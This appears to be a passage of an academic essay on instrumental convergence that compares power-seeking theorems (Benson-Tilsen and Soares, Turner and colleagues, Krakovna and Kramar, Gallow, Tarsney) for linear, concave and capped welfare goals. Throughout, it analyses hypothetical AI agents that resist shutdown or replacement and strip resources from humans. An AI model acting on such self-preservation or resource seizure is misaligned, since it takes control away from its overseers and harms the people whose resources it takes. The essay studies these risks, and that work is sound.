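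The differences between the agents' value functions begin to matter once taking resources is dangerous. Suppose region h has no weight, and any attempt to burn bits there risks leaving the agent with nothing. Leaving region h alone guarantees 5, while a successful attempt gives 10. The linear agent accepts a risk of up to 50%, the square-root agent up to about 29%, and the agent with the bounded function only up to about 0.7%. All of these agents would accept a sufficiently small risk.

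### A cap on the total

Now suppose that extra 1s add nothing once the agent's total reaches some cap. Region h again has no weight, and taking from it is safe.

| Cap on the total | Fewest bits burned in h by an optimal strategy | Most bits burned in h by an optimal strategy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 6 | 10 |
| 6 | 2 | 10 |
| 5 or less | 0 | 10 |

With a cap of 8, the agent still can't get everything it wants from region a alone, so the condition of Theorem 2 holds and it has to burn at least six bits in region h. With a cap of 5 or less, it doesn't need region h, and leaving that region alone is one of its best strategies. Burning all ten bits is equally good, because the cap removes the agent's reason to strip the region but gives it no reason to preserve it.

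The agent's choice then depends on how it breaks ties. It could burn any of 1,024 sets of bits in region h, counting the empty set, and still reach a cap of 5. If it chose a set at random, it would spare the whole region only once in 1,024 times. A real system probably wouldn't choose like this, and might leave the region alone out of habit or because that takes fewer steps, but its goal doesn't require this.

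Giving the region some weight may not help either. With a weight of 0.1 and a cap of 5, leaving region h alone gives 5.6 and stripping it gives 10, and the cap reduces both to 5. For the same reason, an agent with a capped welfare sum could count human welfare in full and still be indifferent to our extinction, if the welfare of other beings could reach the cap without us.

A preference outside the cap works much better. Suppose the agent loses a small amount ε for every bit it changes in region h, and this loss is subtracted after the cap is applied. With a cap of 5, the agent leaves the region alone however small ε is. Without a cap, ε would have to be at least 0.5, because each bit the agent burns in region h is worth 0.5. With the cap, a weak preference for leaving people alone is enough, but the designers still have to provide it.

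Moral philosophers have found a similar problem in satisficing consequentialism, the view that an act is right if its consequences are good enough. *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* (Slater 2023) describes a case from Tim Mulgan in which a trolley with ten people on board is heading for a cliff. Someone could stop it by pushing a heavy sandbag into its path, or by shooting a bystander so that he falls onto the track. The shooting achieves about 90% of the possible good. If 90% is good enough, the view permits the murder even though the sandbag would stop the trolley just as well. The satisficer can still rank the sandbag as better, whereas an agent with a capped goal values both results equally if both reach the cap.

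Benson-Tilsen and Soares also doubt that satisficing would make an AI safe. An AI that only has to meet some threshold could do so by building a second, powerful AI that maximises, and nothing in its goal would count against this.

### Perfect agents and regions that can't fight back

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer people who expect a powerful AI to leave humans alone because there is plenty of energy elsewhere. They point out that an AI can use both the asteroid belt and the Earth. Each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about 100 million joules of chemical energy in living matter. To show that an AI would ignore the Earth, one has to show that it would lose more than it gained by taking these resources. This is a good reply if the AI can always use more energy. If its goal is capped and the asteroid belt is enough to reach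 the cap, the AI has no reason to take the Earth's energy too.

The same reasoning applies to trade. In the model, an agent trades with people only as long as trade brings it more resources than taking theirs by force would.

The authors acknowledge that their agent is unrealistic in two ways. First, it optimises perfectly, which requires it to know practically everything about the world, including the laws of physics. They expect a sufficiently powerful approximate optimiser to strip the same regions if it could work out how, but the model doesn't show when a less capable system would start to do so. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) addresses this question without using regions. It gives conditions under which a very capable agent pursuing almost any fixed goal about outcomes causes a catastrophe, unless its designers supply an impractically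 large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network falls over. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. The proof doesn't require a goal that can always use more resources.

The second limitation is that the agent stands outside its world, with no body or computer in any region, so the model represents self-preservation and self-improvement only crudely. The paper suggests a rule under which the agent loses all its useful actions if certain regions enter certain states, to represent its death. Another rule could let the agent act only once every hundred steps until it acquires a resource that represents computing power. The paper describes both solutions as somewhat ad hoc.

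In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) objects that the model assumes a special environment, with separate regions and particular rules for how resources produce more resources. A result about one kind of environment gives only limited support to a claim as general as instrumental convergence. Tarsney also criticises theorems of this type for assuming that agents add up rewards over time, but this criticism doesn't apply here because Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent values only the final state.

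The rule for resources makes this environment unusually favourable to an agent that takes things from others. An action in region h can use up only the resources that the agent sent there, so everything the agent keeps in reserve or uses in other regions is safe. People in region h might be able to destroy the machines that come to strip the region, but they could never retaliate against the agent's factories somewhere else.

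## Power-seeking theorems and whether they single out welfare-summing goals

Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved their results for one specially built environment. Later power-seeking theorems cover many environments at once and show that, under certain assumptions, most goals favour actions that keep more options open. These theorems cover linear, concave and capped goals alike, so they do not single out goals that can always use more resources. We can also learn little from them about any goal whose content we already know.

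### Rewards, discounting and power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, model the agent's world as a Markov decision process. It has a finite number of states, and at each step the agent picks one of a finite number of actions. The current state and the action together fix the probabilities of the next state, so nothing that happened earlier makes a difference. A reward function R gives every state a number. An agent that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on gets a total of

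R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step comes to 10 in total, and a reward ten steps from now counts for about 35% of its size. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. An optimal policy gives the highest expected total, and V*(s) is that total for an agent that starts in state s.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives people power in this sense, and being tied up takes it away. Their measure is

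Power(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

where E is the average over some range of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in state s and can't change that. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, which stops it from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a shutdown state gets that state's reward at every step, so its power there is 1/2. If it can choose among three states and stay in the best one, its power is 3/4, the average of the highest of three random numbers. But if we considered only reward functions that reward shutdown and nothing else, the shutdown state would give the agent the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a way to compare states under "most" reward functions without deciding how likely each one is.

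### What "most" means

An orbit is the set of reward functions that you get from one reward function by swapping its rewards among the states in every possible way. A reward function that gives three states 10, 5 and 0 has an orbit of six. "Most reward functions favour action a over action b" means that in every orbit, at least as many members favour a as favour b. Members that rank the two actions equally count for neither side. "Most" can therefore mean exactly half, and an orbit whose members are all indifferent also passes the test. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote, and note that designers may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others. (Their full definition also covers probability distributions over reward functions.)

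Two of their results hold for any discount factor:

- **States with more options have more power.** If the options at one state include a copy of the options at another, then the first state has at least as much power under most reward functions.
- **Keeping options open tends to be optimal.** Suppose two actions lead to separate parts of the world that the agent can reach in no other way. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after the other, then most reward functions favour the action with more options.

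An option here is a pattern of visits to states over time, and one set of options includes a copy of another if swapping some pairs of states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. The second result holds because, if a reward function makes the action with fewer options strictly better, swapping the rewards in the smaller part of the world with those of its copy in the larger part makes the other action strictly better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many reward functions strictly favor the action with more options as strictly favor the one with fewer.

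Exact copies are rare in realistic environments, but Turner and colleagues' main theorem applies more widely. It covers agents that maximise long-run average reward (the limit as γ approaches 1), and it only requires comparing the places where an agent could end up. Most of these agents avoid a shutdown state if there are other states in which they could stay forever. In Pac-Man, for example, moving towards a nearby ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while moving away leaves thousands of possible endings. Most reward functions favour moving away, although hardly any resemble the game's own score.

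More power isn't always better for the agent, even in this theory. In one of the paper's examples, a move that keeps three destinations open gives the agent a power of 3/4, and a move that keeps only two of them open gives it 2/3. But the first move is a longer route to those two, so when rewards are drawn at random, a patient agent does best to give up the third destination in two thirds of cases.

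### Counting four outcomes

Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or survive and choose among three others. If its goal gives the four outcomes four different rewards, there are 24 ways to assign them. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of these, and the other 18 favour survival. The sizes of the rewards don't affect this count, so they could be numbers of happy beings, the logarithms of those numbers, or anything else that ranks the outcomes without ties.

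A capped goal produces ties. In the table below, outcomes that fall short of the cap are all equally bad.

| Goal | Ways to assign the rewards | Favour survival | Indifferent | Favour shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four different rewards | 24 | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| Capped, one outcome reaches the cap | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Capped, two outcomes reach it | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Capped, three outcomes reach it | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
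| Capped, all four reach it | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Survival gets at least three times as many votes as shutdown in every row, so the theorems hold for capped goals too. But when three of the four outcomes reach the cap, three of the four arrangements leave the agent indifferent. As in the Bit Universe, a very small preference added outside the cap would be enough to decide the agent's choice in those arrangements, here in favour of shutdown.

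The three-to-one ratio is one case of a general rule. In a blog post, *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, Turner explains that if the larger set of options contains n separate copies of the smaller one, then at least n/(n + 1) of every orbit either favours the larger set or is indifferent. With three copies this is 75%, and with 500 it is 99.8%. Turner expects that in the real world, where an agent that stays alive can do trillions of things, nearly all of every orbit would make survival optimal.

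### Agents that don't maximise

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proved this rule and showed that it depends on whether changing the agent's goal redirects its behaviour, not on whether the agent chooses optimally. A way of making decisions is retargetable if, for every goal that leads the agent to the smaller set of outcomes, n rearranged versions of that goal lead it to the larger set, and no two goals share a rearranged version. Each orbit then contains at least n goals that lead to the larger set for every one that leads to the smaller set. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that takes the same action whatever its goal, because that agent isn't retargetable.

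Many other agents do meet the condition, including agents that usually but not always choose better outcomes, agents that consider a few outcomes at random and take the best, and agents that pick at random from the top 10% of outcomes. Agents that *minimise* utility also meet it. The theorem covers an agent that tries to minimise total welfare just as it covers one that tries to maximise it, because the theorem depends on how many outcomes each action leaves open.

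The theorems also cover satisficers, which Turner and Tadepalli define as agents that pick at random among all outcomes that are good enough. In one of their examples, Pac-Man can die, get a cherry or get an apple. The rewards 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways, and any outcome worth at least 3 is good enough. Two of the assignments favour survival, four give death and survival equal chances, and none favours death.

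When three of the four outcomes in the earlier table are good enough, a satisficer is more likely to survive than not in all four arrangements. If shutdown is the outcome that isn't good enough, it always survives. Otherwise it picks one of the three that are, two of which require survival. When shutdown is good enough, the satisficer gains nothing by surviving, so its tendency to survive comes from how it breaks ties. An agent with a capped goal could break ties differently.

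Retargetability also depends on the learning algorithm's ability. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a player can find a key in the first room but has to leave the room to get a sword, a torch or an amulet. Suppose an agent's reward is a weighted sum of the items it holds at the end. Of the ways to assign four given weights to the items, at least three favour leaving for every one that favours staying. But the learning algorithm DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, whatever the weights are. Turner and Tadepalli expect better learning algorithms to be more retargetable, and therefore more likely to produce agents that seek power.

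### Goals that agents learn in training

Developers don't pick an agent's goal at random from an orbit, and training may not give the agent the goal they intended. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore considers only the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the agent's behaviour. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

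Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can accept shutdown or carry on. From there, it can't return to any state it saw in training. The training data place no limits on the rewards of the new states, so swapping the rewards of two of these states gives another goal that fits the data equally well. If accepting shutdown is optimal under some goal, swapping the reward for shutdown with that of a state the agent can visit repeatedly makes carrying on better, because the agent gets the high reward many times instead of once. If there are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

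The proof requires the agent to give enough weight to future reward. If the agent needs five steps to reach the rewarding state and five more for each return, the discount factor γ must exceed about 0.86. The proof also assumes that the agent learns a goal, that no reward is negative, and that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set.

The last assumption is the most doubtful, and CoinRun is evidence against it. Almost every reward function in the compatible set assigns unrelated rewards to the states of a new level, so an agent with a randomly chosen one would probably have gone to an arbitrary spot. The real agent had learned something much simpler. Training can produce the wrong goal, but it seems to favour goals with a simple structure, and the proof gives no reason to think that most of these simple goals favour survival.

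The model also fits welfare-summing goals badly. In it, the agent visits the shutdown state once and gets no further reward. But for an agent that adds up everyone's welfare, what happens after it is switched off still counts, because other beings go on living. Total welfare can also be negative, which the proof rules out.

### Why the theorems don't single out welfare sums

The sum in these theorems is over time, but a welfare-summing goal also needs a sum over beings. R(s) could be the total welfare of everyone alive in state s, but it could also be their average welfare, the number of paperclips, or 1 if anyone has a cup of tea and 0 otherwise. The agent adds up discounted rewards over time in all these cases, and the theorems don't distinguish between them.

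Even the sum over time differs somewhat from the one a welfare-summing goal requires. A discount factor below 1 makes later lives count for less. Maximising the long-run average avoids discounting, but a billion happy years followed by an endless empty universe then has a value of zero, the same as a universe that was empty from the start. A welfare-summing goal counts those billion years in full.

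Orbits create a deeper difficulty. Suppose the world has three regions, each either empty or full of happy beings, and the reward is the number of full regions. The eight possible states have rewards of 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3. The orbit consists of the 1,120 different ways to assign these rewards to the states. Only eight of them add up value region by region, and seven of those treat empty space as better than happy beings in at least one region. The other 1,112 aren't sums over regions at all. Most might, for instance, rank a world with one full region above a world with three. A welfare sum is one highly structured member of its orbit, so what most members favour is weak evidence about what it favours.

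One could instead swap weights among features of the world, as Turner and Tadepalli do with the key, the sword, the torch and the amulet. If an agent's goal gives weight to happy minds, paperclips, statues and chess games, then swapping the weights turns a goal that mostly values welfare into one that mostly values paperclips. Every member of this smaller orbit has a simple structure. A result about most of them could support the claim that agents with very different goals tend to avoid shutdown, but it wouldn't single out the goal that values happy minds, which would be one of the four.

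When we know an agent's goal, we can work out its incentives directly, and they may differ from those that most goals would produce. Suppose one action lets an agent arrange a planet in any of a thousand ways, the best of which yields 1,000 units of welfare. Another action always leads to ten planets that already have the best arrangement, worth 10,000 units. If the 1,001 possible outcomes all have different rewards, 1,000 out of every 1,001 ways of assigning those rewards favour the first action. The welfare-summing agent chooses the second. More resources usually bring more options, but when an agent has to choose between the two, a goal that is linear in resources favours resources.

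The same agent would also accept shutdown if that led to more welfare. For example, it would let its developers replace it with a system that would create 5% more welfare, but it would resist a replacement that would create 5% less if it could do so at no risk.

### Adding risk

The shape of the agent's goal matters once survival involves a gamble. Most power-seeking theorems don't apply directly here, because swapping states can't turn a certain outcome into a gamble. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can break the symmetry their average-reward theorem needs.

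Suppose resisting shutdown has an even chance of success. If the agent succeeds, it chooses among three outcomes, and if it fails, it gets a fifth outcome. The five outcomes contain 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 equally happy beings, in some order. Under a linear goal, an outcome's value is the number of beings. Under a concave goal, it is the logarithm of that number, and under a capped goal, it stops rising at 10 beings. The table counts the 120 ways of assigning the five numbers to the outcomes.

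| Goal | Resist shutdown | Indifferent | Accept shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 96 | 0 | 24 |
| Concave (logarithm) | 66 | 18 | 36 |
| Capped at 10 beings | 24 | 72 | 24 |

Without the risk of failure, the linear and concave goals gave the same count. With it, the linear goal still favours resisting by four to one, but the concave goal favours it by less than two to one, and the capped goal is evenly split when it isn't indifferent.

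These are still counts over rearranged goals, so a specific example helps. Shutdown leaves 100 happy beings, failed resistance leaves 1, and successful resistance allows up to 10,000. Resistance has an even chance of success. The linear agent expects about 5,000 beings from resisting, so it resists. The logarithmic agent is indifferent, since 100 is halfway between 1 and 10,000 on a logarithmic scale. The capped agent accepts shutdown, because 100 beings already exceed its cap and failed resistance would leave it below the cap.

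### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that Turner and colleagues' theorems support the wrong premise. The usual argument for an AI catastrophe requires that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The theorems concern shutdown, which matters later in the argument, when someone suggests switching off an AI that is already trying to take over. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, because people also value fairness and the welfare of others. An agent could also use power, in Turner and colleagues' sense, to help humanity or save the whales.

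Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say they haven't proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. It is easier to argue that an agent with a linear goal would take resources from others, because it can always use more, including ours. But this argument rests on the content of the goal and doesn't need the theorems.

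In the next objection, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can move between but never leave, where it might spend its time counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. In the four-outcome example, replacing the one shutdown outcome with nine dream outcomes would give Dreamland the highest reward in 75% of the arrangements.

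Defenders of the theorems must then either accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case the danger has an easy solution, or reply that a sensible agent would see all the dream states as much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy with that reply, but points out that it abandons the method of counting states. A reader of Turner's blog post similarly noted that splitting one outcome into two finer ones changes the ratio, and Turner agreed.

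For a welfare-summing agent, the second reply is clearly right. Counting sheep in nine different ways produces no more welfare than counting them in one way, so all nine dream outcomes have the same value. The agent then has no more reason to enter Dreamland than to accept an ordinary shutdown, so Dreamland wouldn't make it safe. But the same reasoning undermines counting the outcomes that survival makes possible, since many of those may also differ only in ways that don't affect welfare.

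The third objection is that an agent acts on the goal it has, regardless of what rearranged versions of that goal would favour. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would produce a robber, but this doesn't mean Thorstad was close to being one. If blackmail and murder are added to the list, three quarters of the rearrangements favour some crime, but Thorstad is no more likely to commit one.

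Defenders can reply that the count is useful when we don't know what an agent wants. Turner and colleagues suggest that, without other information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking where their conditions hold. Krakovna and Kramar narrow the uncertainty to goals that fit the training data. Thorstad expects a capable system to learn values much more reliably than this implies, and reports asking GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer sooner. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is evidence that the model can recognise a bad plan, but weaker evidence about which goal a more capable system would act on in an unfamiliar situation. The appeal to uncertainty doesn't apply to a welfare-summing agent, because we know its final goal by definition.

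### Goals about whole histories

The size of the tendency also depends on what the agent's goal can be about. Suppose an agent chooses between two buttons three times, and one of the buttons at the first choice shuts it down. If it survives, each later choice produces a different picture on a screen, but if it is shut down, the screen stays blank whatever it does.

| What the goal can assign any value to | Possibilities after shutdown | Possibilities after survival | Share of arrangements that favour survival, without ties |
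|---|---|---|---|
| The last picture | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| The whole sequence of pictures | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| The whole history, including the agent's own choices | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

In the last row, the agent's later choices count as part of the history even though they no longer have any effect. Each first choice is then followed by the same number of histories, so the tendency to survive disappears. As the number of choices grows, the share in the middle row approaches 100%, but the share in the last row stays at one half.

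One could reasonably object that nobody wants an AI that cares about exactly which useless buttons it presses. Most goals of this kind would make an agent act apparently at random. But this objection relies on knowledge about which goals are realistic, and using that knowledge means we are no longer counting all goals equally. A welfare-summing goal treats two histories as equally good if they contain the same total welfare, so it belongs to a tiny and unusual part of the set in every row of the table.

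### Turner's later view

In May 2023, Turner added a note to the blog post about ratios, calling the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner's reasons are that reward functions aren't goals and real policies aren't optimal. Training usually uses reward to adjust the network's parameters, and an agent rewarded for something needn't end up wanting it, or wanting reward. Turner considers the later paper with Tadepalli more realistic because it treats the reward function as an input to training. In that paper, the step from different rewards to different internal goals is still speculative.

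This criticism is serious for predicting what training will produce. It has less force against a claim about an agent that already has a certain goal and plans well, since that claim doesn't depend on how the agent acquired the goal. Turner and colleagues' mathematics could still apply to the goals that such an agent represents internally. Tarsney thinks results of this kind are more likely to predict behaviour when an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, and less useful in the many situations where no relevant notion of power ranks the agent's options.

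## Decision theory for agents with unknown goals

People who build or study a powerful AI system may not know what its goals are. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, and Tarsney use decision theory to work out what a rational agent would probably do if its goal were chosen at random. Gallow finds no general tendency to acquire resources, while Tarsney finds that certain kinds of power attract most such agents. They disagree partly because they compare different things. Tarsney also proves that some choices depend on how easily the agent is satisfied, and linear and capped goals differ in this respect.

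### Gallow's random desires

Bostrom argues that because resources would help most agents, most agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow objects that this doesn't follow. Being a billionaire would help Gallow in many ways, but he is unlikely to try to become one, given the time it would take and the chance of failure. Similarly, an agent that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would do worse if it stopped to gather resources on the way. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, reaches a similar conclusion by examining the two main philosophical accounts of what it means for an action to promote a goal. He argues that neither implies that almost every agent has a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources.

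Gallow's model has a superintelligent agent called Sia and a finite number of "worlds", each a way that everything might turn out. Sia's desires give each world W a number D(W), which is higher the better Sia likes that world. Gallow treats these numbers as random and makes three assumptions:

- The expected value of D(W) is the same for every world.
- D(W) is as likely to be above that value by any given amount as below it by the same amount.
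- Learning how much Sia likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much it likes the others.

Sia picks the act with the highest expected utility. Gallow proves that for any two acts, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second. The difference between their expected utilities is a weighted sum of the random numbers D(W), with weights that add up to zero, so it is as likely to be positive as negative. This holds even if one act is to build a thousand power stations and the other is to build none.

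When there are more than two acts, some can be more likely than others to come out best. Gallow finds three biases.

**Leaving less to chance.** Suppose one act has only one possible result, another has two equally likely results, and a third has four. If the numbers D(W) follow the same bell curve and the three acts lead to different worlds, the probabilities that each act is best are about 38%, 33% and 29%. The expected utility of an act with more possible results tends to be closer to the average, so the act is less likely to be the best or the worst.

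**Having more choices later.** Suppose Sia is offered ten prizes, one a day, and can take the day's prize or wait for the next. Taking a prize ends the game. Nine of the ten possible plans start with waiting, so if all the plans are equally likely, Sia waits on the first day with 90% probability.

Suppose Sia can either keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or change its desires so that it is certain to take the first prize. Keeping them leaves two possible worlds to choose from, and changing them leaves one. If the values Sia assigns to these three worlds all follow the same distribution, it keeps its desires two thirds of the time.

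Gallow doesn't think these biases favour acquiring resources. Better technology or greater intelligence may make the future less predictable, because Sia can't foresee what it will do with them. Killing everyone might also reduce the number of choices Sia faces later, since other people's decisions often force us to make new ones.

A bias towards having more choices can favour risking death. Suppose Sia can either stop safely or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying, and gets the same choice again if it survives. More plans begin with playing than with stopping. If there are at most two rounds and Sia commits to a whole plan in advance, it starts by playing about 64% of the time, under the same bell-curve assumption.

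Even with these biases, each particular act can be unlikely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either.

### What Gallow's model leaves out

One reader of Gallow's draft on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, objected that none of the models contained anything like the actions on Bostrom's list. Agents gather resources to be in a better position later, and a model with a single choice between two acts cannot represent this. The reader proposed a model with a million time steps and a world described by a thousand numbers. Some actions would change those numbers slightly, while others would give the agent better predictions, better technology or more resources for later changes. The reader expected most agents with random goals to build up their abilities first and use them afterwards.

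Gallow replied that his results cover every decision, including a choice between long plans. For any two complete plans, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. He accepted that more plans may begin with gathering resources, but thought that such plans might also leave more to chance, and said he did not know which bias would be stronger in the reader's model.

Suppose, for example, that Sia has two plans that take effect immediately and have certain results, and ten plans that gather resources first. If all twelve are equally predictable, there is an 83% chance that the best plan is one of the ten. As the results of those ten become less predictable, their expected utilities all approach the average. The best plan is then one of the ten only if both immediate plans are worse than average, and the chance of that is 25%.

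Gallow's results about pairs of plans don't seem to settle whether agents gather resources. If resources make many more plans possible, an agent can be likely to choose *some* plan that uses them, even though it is no more likely to prefer any one of those plans to a plan without resources than the reverse.

Another reader doubted the assumption that Sia's attitudes to different worlds are independent, since similar worlds should have similar values. A welfare-summing goal does give similar worlds similar values, so Gallow's random desires are as poor a guide to it as the other members of its orbit are. Thorstad concludes from Gallow's work that showing AI systems will seek power in a harmful way requires substantive assumptions about their nature and motives. One such assumption is that a system's goal sums welfare and that more resources can always produce more welfare.

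### Tarsney's four kinds of power

Tarsney compares positions from which an agent can choose among many plans. He represents a situation as a decision tree, in which some branching points are choices, others are chance events with fixed probabilities, and every path ends in an outcome. A plan for the whole tree gives each outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls these probabilities together a lottery. An agent's power depends on which lotteries it can choose.

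The agent maximises the expected value of a utility function that assigns each outcome a number from 0 to 1. This function is random, but Tarsney assumes less about it than Gallow does. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes must give an equally likely function, every range of possible functions must have some positive probability, and the agent almost certainly doesn't value all outcomes equally. The utilities don't have to be independent. If two options are equally good, the agent picks one at random.

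Suppose there are three outcomes, A, B and C, and compare three positions:

- **No control.** Each outcome has a probability of 1/3, whatever the agent does.
- **Control over A.** The agent can leave things as they are or raise the probability of A to 1/2, which leaves 1/4 each for B and C.
- **General control.** The agent can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves 1/4 for each of the others.

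With control over A, the agent has every option it had before and some new ones. It strictly prefers this position to having no control if it values A above the average of the three outcomes, and is otherwise indifferent. A random agent that breaks ties at random therefore chooses control over A more than half the time. If exactly one outcome is good, for example, it does so two thirds of the time.

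General control attracts every agent that isn't indifferent between all three outcomes, because at least one outcome must then be better than average. Tarsney calls the two cases inclusion and interiority. Under interiority, the agent can shift the probabilities a little in any direction from any lottery it had before. The other two definitions apply the same tests after swapping the labels on the outcomes, so power over A and B can count as equal to power over B and C.

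| Kind of power | What the stronger position offers | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery in the weaker position, and more | Chooses it more than half the time |
| Interiority | Room to shift every one of those lotteries in any direction | Almost certainly chooses it |
| Inclusion after relabelling | A relabelled copy of every lottery in the weaker position, and more | Chooses it at least half the time |
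| Interiority after relabelling | Room to shift every relabelled lottery in any direction | Chooses it more than half the time |

All four are convergent goals in at least a weak sense. But when one option includes another's lotteries only after outcomes are relabelled, its extra lotteries may not make it more likely to be chosen. Suppose the first option gives outcomes A, B and C probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), and the second offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping A and B turns the first option into one of the second's lotteries. However, an agent that prefers A to B always takes the first option, and one that prefers B to A always takes the second, so each option is equally likely to be chosen.

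Survival usually counts as power by inclusion, because an agent that stays alive can normally do nothing and get the result it would have got by dying. Free information also counts, because an agent can ignore what it learns. Money, energy and computing power come closer to interiority if they help with whatever the agent wants, though Tarsney grants that this is quite an idealisation. He also accepts that real choices are rarely this simple, since almost every action rules out something that another would have left open.

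The result about interiority doesn't apply to an agent that is certain it has reached the cap on its goal, so it doesn't conflict with that agent having no use for more power. The result requires a lottery from which the agent could shift the probabilities in any direction. Such a lottery must give every outcome at least a small probability, including outcomes that fall short, so the agent can't yet be certain of reaching the cap. The result therefore covers Bostrom's AI, which can never be quite sure it has made 32 paperclips.

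How much an agent would risk for more power is a separate matter. Suppose trying to move from no control to general control risks the worst outcome. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the other two at 0 would accept a risk of up to one third. An agent that values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0 would accept at most one ninth, because it already has a two-thirds chance of a good outcome.

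Tarsney's results also depend on different choices being able to lead to the same outcome. Gallow thinks real agents might care how they reached an outcome, so that calculating pi without interruption and calculating it after a war would count as different outcomes. If every outcome includes a record of the agent's first choice, different first choices can never lead to the same outcome. Neither inclusion nor interiority can then hold between positions reached by different first choices, and only the weak result about relabelled inclusion still holds.

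Tarsney discusses one case of this kind, an agent with an intrinsic aversion to seeking power. If such agents are possible, no kind of power is certain to attract every agent. But if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than a fondness for it, so he thinks most agents might still tend to choose more power.

### Why no complete ranking works

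All four definitions leave many positions unranked. A single number for the power of any position would be more useful. One option is to take the highest probability the agent could give to each set of outcomes, then average over all the sets. However, Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can predict what random agents will do in every case.

Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes. In the first position, it can rule out any one of them, and the other nine then have a probability of 1/9 each. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12, which leaves 1/12 for each of the rest. The table shows the expected utility of each position for agents that value some of the outcomes at 1 and the others at 0.

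| Number of good outcomes | Can rule one out | Can make one likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/9 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| 6 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 7 | 7/9 | 3/4 |
| 9 | 1 | 11/12 |

An agent that accepts every outcome but one prefers the power to rule out the bad outcome, which raises its chance of an acceptable outcome from 11/12 to 1. An agent that values only one outcome prefers the power to make that outcome likelier, which gives it a 1/4 chance of getting it instead of 1/9. In this family of agents, the preference switches at six good outcomes, with agents that have fewer preferring the second power and agents that have more preferring the first.

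A complete ranking has to put one of the two positions first or rank them equally. Putting the power to rule out an outcome first fails when nearly all agents value only one outcome, and putting the other position first fails when nearly all agents are content with nine outcomes. Ranking them equally fails in both cases. Tarsney's three conditions allow either population, because they don't restrict how many outcomes an agent is likely to find good. To predict which position most agents would choose, we need to know something about their goals.

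### Whether linear goals are hard to please

Tarsney calls agents that find most outcomes nearly as good as possible "easy to please", and agents that find most outcomes nearly as bad as possible "hard to please". He doesn't discuss welfare-summing goals, so applying these terms to them is an inference. Under a linear goal, most futures that use few resources are nearly worthless compared with the best reachable outcome, so an agent with that goal resembles one that values only a single outcome. An agent with a capped goal may be content with nearly all of those futures.

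For example, suppose the ten outcomes are futures in which different shares of the reachable resources serve the agent's goal. The share is zero in one future, 1% in eight, and 100% in one. The next table uses the three example goals from the beginning.

| Goal | Value of a 1% future | Can rule one out | Can make one likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Concave | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
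| Capped | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |

The linear agent wants the power to make the best future likelier, while the other two want to rule out the worst.

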